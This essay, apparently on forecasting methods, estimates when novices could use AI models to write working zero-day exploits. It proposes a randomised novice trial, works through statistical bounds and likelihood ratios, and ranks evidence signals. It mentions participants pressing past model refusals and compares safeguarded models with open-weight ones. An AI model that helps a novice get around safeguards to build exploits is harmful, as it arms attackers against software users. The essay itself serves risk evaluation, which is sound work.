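| Proof | Performs an agreed forbidden action in at least five of ten runs on a fresh, isolated copy | Accept a crash: earlier. Require that the victim do nothing: later |
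| Judges | Three independent researchers, who see the full record and consult the maker | Accept the user's own account: earlier, with more false results |
| Number of people | One | Require a quarter of hobbyists: much later |

The rule about the flaw determines whether some exploits count. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but ordinary users could not yet install them. The flaws were n-days because Mozilla knew about them, but the exploits would count if "zero-day" meant only that no patch was available.

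Duplicate discoveries are another difficulty. A post on anchor.host describes how its author, directing Claude Opus 4.8, found a serious flaw in Elementor Pro, a WordPress plugin, in about two hours. The security company Wordfence paid $15,600 for the report, then found that Tin Pham had reported the same flaw earlier. A forecaster might have answered "yes" when Wordfence paid and "no" afterwards. The rule in the table avoids this because it depends only on what the software's maker knew on the day the exploit worked, so an earlier report to someone else would not disqualify the find.

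A precise rule can also exclude an event that clearly matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US export-control directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came shortly after the survey closed, but it would not have counted because Anthropic had already released both models. Asking two or three related questions reduces the risk that the result depends on how one awkward case is classified.

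People can interpret a question differently even when its terms are carefully defined. When METR surveyed forecasters about AI progress tripling in speed, some participants' written reasons suggested that they had understood the central terms differently.

Somebody also has to look for the event for it to be counted. Halstead and Righetti defined Elite Exploit Uplift as the finding of a study, so under their definition it could not happen unless someone ran the study. The question above has a similar weakness, since the answer would still be "no" if a hobbyist succeeded and told nobody. A trial would make a success much less likely to go unnoticed.

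### A trial with novices

The most informative trial would randomly assign novices to work with or without a model on isolated copies of real, current software. Each participant could have about five days and a $1,000 AI budget, to match RAND's lowest level of attacker.

The participants without AI would have ordinary internet search. The others could use either an open-weight model in a published harness or a closed public model with its usual safeguards. Comparing results from the two would give a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder a beginner. A trial that used only closed models could not easily show whether participants failed because the model lacked the ability or because it refused. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, 40% of the participants who met refusals needed three or more follow-up requests.

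The targets should include little-examined plugins as well as hardened programs. A beginner has already exploited a plugin, so if nobody in the trial managed it, the organisers would have reason to suspect a fault in their set-up. The test copies would be unable to connect to anyone else's systems. The organisers would report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker and publish the success rates, but not the exploits or the conversations that produced them.

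Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and asked what went wrong. One, who worked on a cybersecurity study, said a public model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer get the older version. An open-weight model avoids this problem because researchers can keep their own copy.

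Another interviewee expected cheating to be a greater problem than in a drug trial, because people in the group without AI can easily open a chatbot. The interviewees suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites, and letting participants admit to cheating without penalty at the end. They warned that someone who has never used AI may gain little from it at first but much more after six months of practice. A short course for everyone would reduce that problem, and the organisers could record each person's earlier experience with AI.

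Recruiting enough people is feasible. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports 527 usable teams of non-experts from over 7,000 people invited. A hacking trial of that size would be expensive because specialists would have to check every claimed exploit.

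The organisers would also need to publish quickly. Aguirre and colleagues finished their trial in January 2026 and published it in May, but according to RAND, newer agents could already solve all of the trial's challenges by April. RAND also recommends that future tests include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Including defenders would be valuable for estimating harm, but this question does not require them because the exploit only has to work on a private copy.

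### What a small trial can establish

Suppose 20 novices try and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be well above zero. To find out how far above, take the rate p at which n people would all fail just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 20 people, p is about 14%. This is the 95% upper bound, so the trial gives good reason to doubt only higher rates. The last column of the table multiplies each bound by GovAI's rough count of one million hobbyist hackers.

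| Novices, all of whom fail | 95% upper bound | Same share of one million hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 110 | 2.7% | 27,000 |
| 527 | 0.6% | 6,000 |

Even if all 527 people in the trial failed, thousands of hobbyists might be able to succeed. One success is enough to meet the forecast's condition, so a failed trial can make an early date less likely but cannot rule it out. A single confirmed success among the 527 would settle the question.

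One or two successes with AI would answer the forecast question but leave the size of the uplift very uncertain. Suppose a trial has 60 people in each group and nobody succeeds without AI. On a standard exact test, six successes with AI would meet the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require nine.

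### How far one result should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one view over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one view is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two views: that a low-skill user can already get a Level 3 exploit with public models, and that this is at least two years away. A trial then reports that a novice has succeeded, but judges have not yet checked the claim. Suppose also that the probability of such a report is 0.6 if the first view is right and 0.1 if the second is right.

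If 5% of novices can do it, a trial of 20 people has a 64% chance of at least one success, so 0.6 is about right. The 0.1 covers possible mistakes, such as a novice who hid some experience or a flaw the maker already knew about.

If a trial has a 60% chance of reporting success when a low-skill user can already prompt an AI system to produce a working zero-day exploit, and a 10% chance when they can't, a reported success has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The odds go from 1:1 to 6:1, so the probability that this is already possible rises from 50% to 86%. If the trial reported no success, the ratio would be 0.4 / 0.9, and the probability would fall from 50% to 31%.

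Suppose the trial did report a success, but a year passes without investigators detecting a criminal who fits the description. The probability of no detection might be 0.7 if such exploits are already possible and 0.95 if they are not. It is high in both cases because most amateurs have easier ways to break into systems, and investigators miss many exploits or cannot tell who wrote them. The odds that such exploits are already possible fall from 6:1 to about 4.4:1, which lowers the probability only from 86% to 82%.

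The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 20% would reach 60% after the reported success, not 86%. The example also leaves out the possibility that the ability is about one year away. If all three views start out equally likely, and the report had a 0.2 probability of appearing under the "one year" view, the probability of "already possible" rises from 33% to 67%.

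Forecasters can easily misuse this method by counting the same evidence more than once, for example by treating ten news articles about one novice's success as ten successes. They may also be tempted to choose the probabilities after seeing the result, when almost any outcome can seem to have been likely all along.

### Ranking the signals

A signal that would change the estimate a lot may be too unlikely to be worth waiting for. *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of how to choose questions about AI risk, accounts for this by ranking questions by expected change, which combines the size of the change with its likelihood. The researchers interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and asked eight skilled forecasters how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the study's questions were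 on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting platforms. Eight people is a very small sample, but the measure is useful.

The next table applies a simple version to the two views, again starting from even odds. With even odds, the average change across both outcomes, signal and no signal, is half the difference between the two probabilities. All the probabilities are illustrative.

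| Signal over the next year | Probability if already possible | Probability if two years away | "Already possible" moves from 50% to | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shorten the estimate** | | | | |
| A novice trial reports a success | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 25 points |
| An open-weight model exploits unknown flaws in hardened software from a simple request | 0.7 | 0.35 | 67% | 17.5 points |
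| Investigators confirm an amateur's zero-day in an attack | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 12.5 points |
| **Lengthen the estimate** | | | | |
| Two novice trials both fail | 0.25 | 0.85 | 23% | 30 points |
| New models find few exploitable flaws in hardened software | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% | 15 points |
| Tests keep finding that restrictions stop novices | 0.3 | 0.5 | 38% | 10 points |

A confirmed zero-day exploit made by an amateur would change the forecast as much as a successful trial would. It ranks lower because investigators probably would not detect one even if amateurs could already produce them. Forecasters can also commission a trial, but finding an amateur's exploit depends on a criminal making a mistake.

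Two failed trials would be strong evidence, though slightly weaker than multiplying their likelihood ratios suggests. If both used the same model or the same unusually difficult targets, they could fail for the same reason. A second trial would be most persuasive if it used a newer model and different software.

Exploit scores for open-weight models are the easiest evidence to obtain, since anyone with enough computing power can test the model. Epoch AI's Firefox result is a partial example, because GLM-5.3 started from published fixes and specialists ran the test. It is harder to estimate from a score how likely people are to succeed with the model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), human experts and language models imitating experts estimated how results on two hacking benchmarks would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack and how often they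 succeed. This method makes the assumptions explicit, but they are still judgements.

The strongest evidence that the number of exploitable flaws had fallen would be a new generation of models searching a program thoroughly and still finding few. A month with few discoveries after one round of repairs would be weaker evidence, as the repeated searches of Firefox showed.

Restrictions are last because they have to hold for every suitable model. Forecasters have been more hopeful about restrictions in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material.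 Suppliers can't screen for exploits in the same way because making one doesn't require ordering such material.

### Evidence that should move the forecast very little

Security companies warned about unskilled attackers throughout 2026. Because they sell protection, they would probably have issued similar warnings even if beginners were still two years away from producing Level 3 exploits. A warning with a probability of 0.95 if beginners are ready and 0.85 if they are two years away would raise a 50% estimate that they are ready to only 53%. Forescout's measured success rates, for example, are more useful than its warning about inexperienced attackers.

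Expert demonstrations were strong evidence when they were new, because they showed that models could produce Level 3 exploits at all. Another demonstration adds much less, because people now expect it. In METR's survey, forecasters said that seeing AI beat people on a set of day-long research tasks would hardly change their forecasts, since many already expected it. But success on month-long, open-ended projects would have raised the superforecasters' median probability of a tripling in the speed of progress from 8% to 18%.

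Demonstrations also often omit the obstacles that a beginner would face. Anthropic found that its public models could write some exploits for known flaws "with our safeguards turned off", but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A demonstration would be much more informative if independent judges could read the complete record to check how much expert knowledge went into it.

Raw counts of flaws are hard to interpret for other reasons. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions that used some AI help rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. Researchers reported their own use of AI, and the figures do not separate beginners from professionals who had adopted a new tool. A rising total is also hard to project forward, because it may mean that more people can find flaws or that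 defenders are using up the easy ones. Wordfence could make its figures far more useful by asking submitters how much experience they have and whether they can write code.

### How forecasters have responded to surprises

AI has often gained capabilities sooner than recent forecasts predicted. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

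The Institute's biosecurity survey had a similar result. Most participants didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

These misses justify moving a 2025 forecast of exploit-writing ability to an earlier date, but not moving every AI forecast by the same amount. They all concerned what a model could do on a test, and a beginner's success also depends on access, patience and judgement. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, which is a good reason to calculate that trend before consulting anyone's intuition.

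Progress can still outpace the trend in a year like 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

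The same panel changed its long-term views only modestly. Over nine months, experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. They may have been too cautious, or they may have already expected much of the progress they saw.

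*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a sensible account of when to update further. Its author found two new models well above expectations but made only a fairly small update, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. When the next models also exceeded expectations, the author made a larger one. Updates can also go the other way. A year earlier, Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimate of the chance of very early dates for automated AI research, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

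Naming such evidence in advance helps. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster said that a clear acceleration in METR's trend, beyond steady exponential growth, would make their timelines much shorter. Someone forecasting low-skill exploits could do the same by writing down a probability for each row of the signals table and a date to check it.
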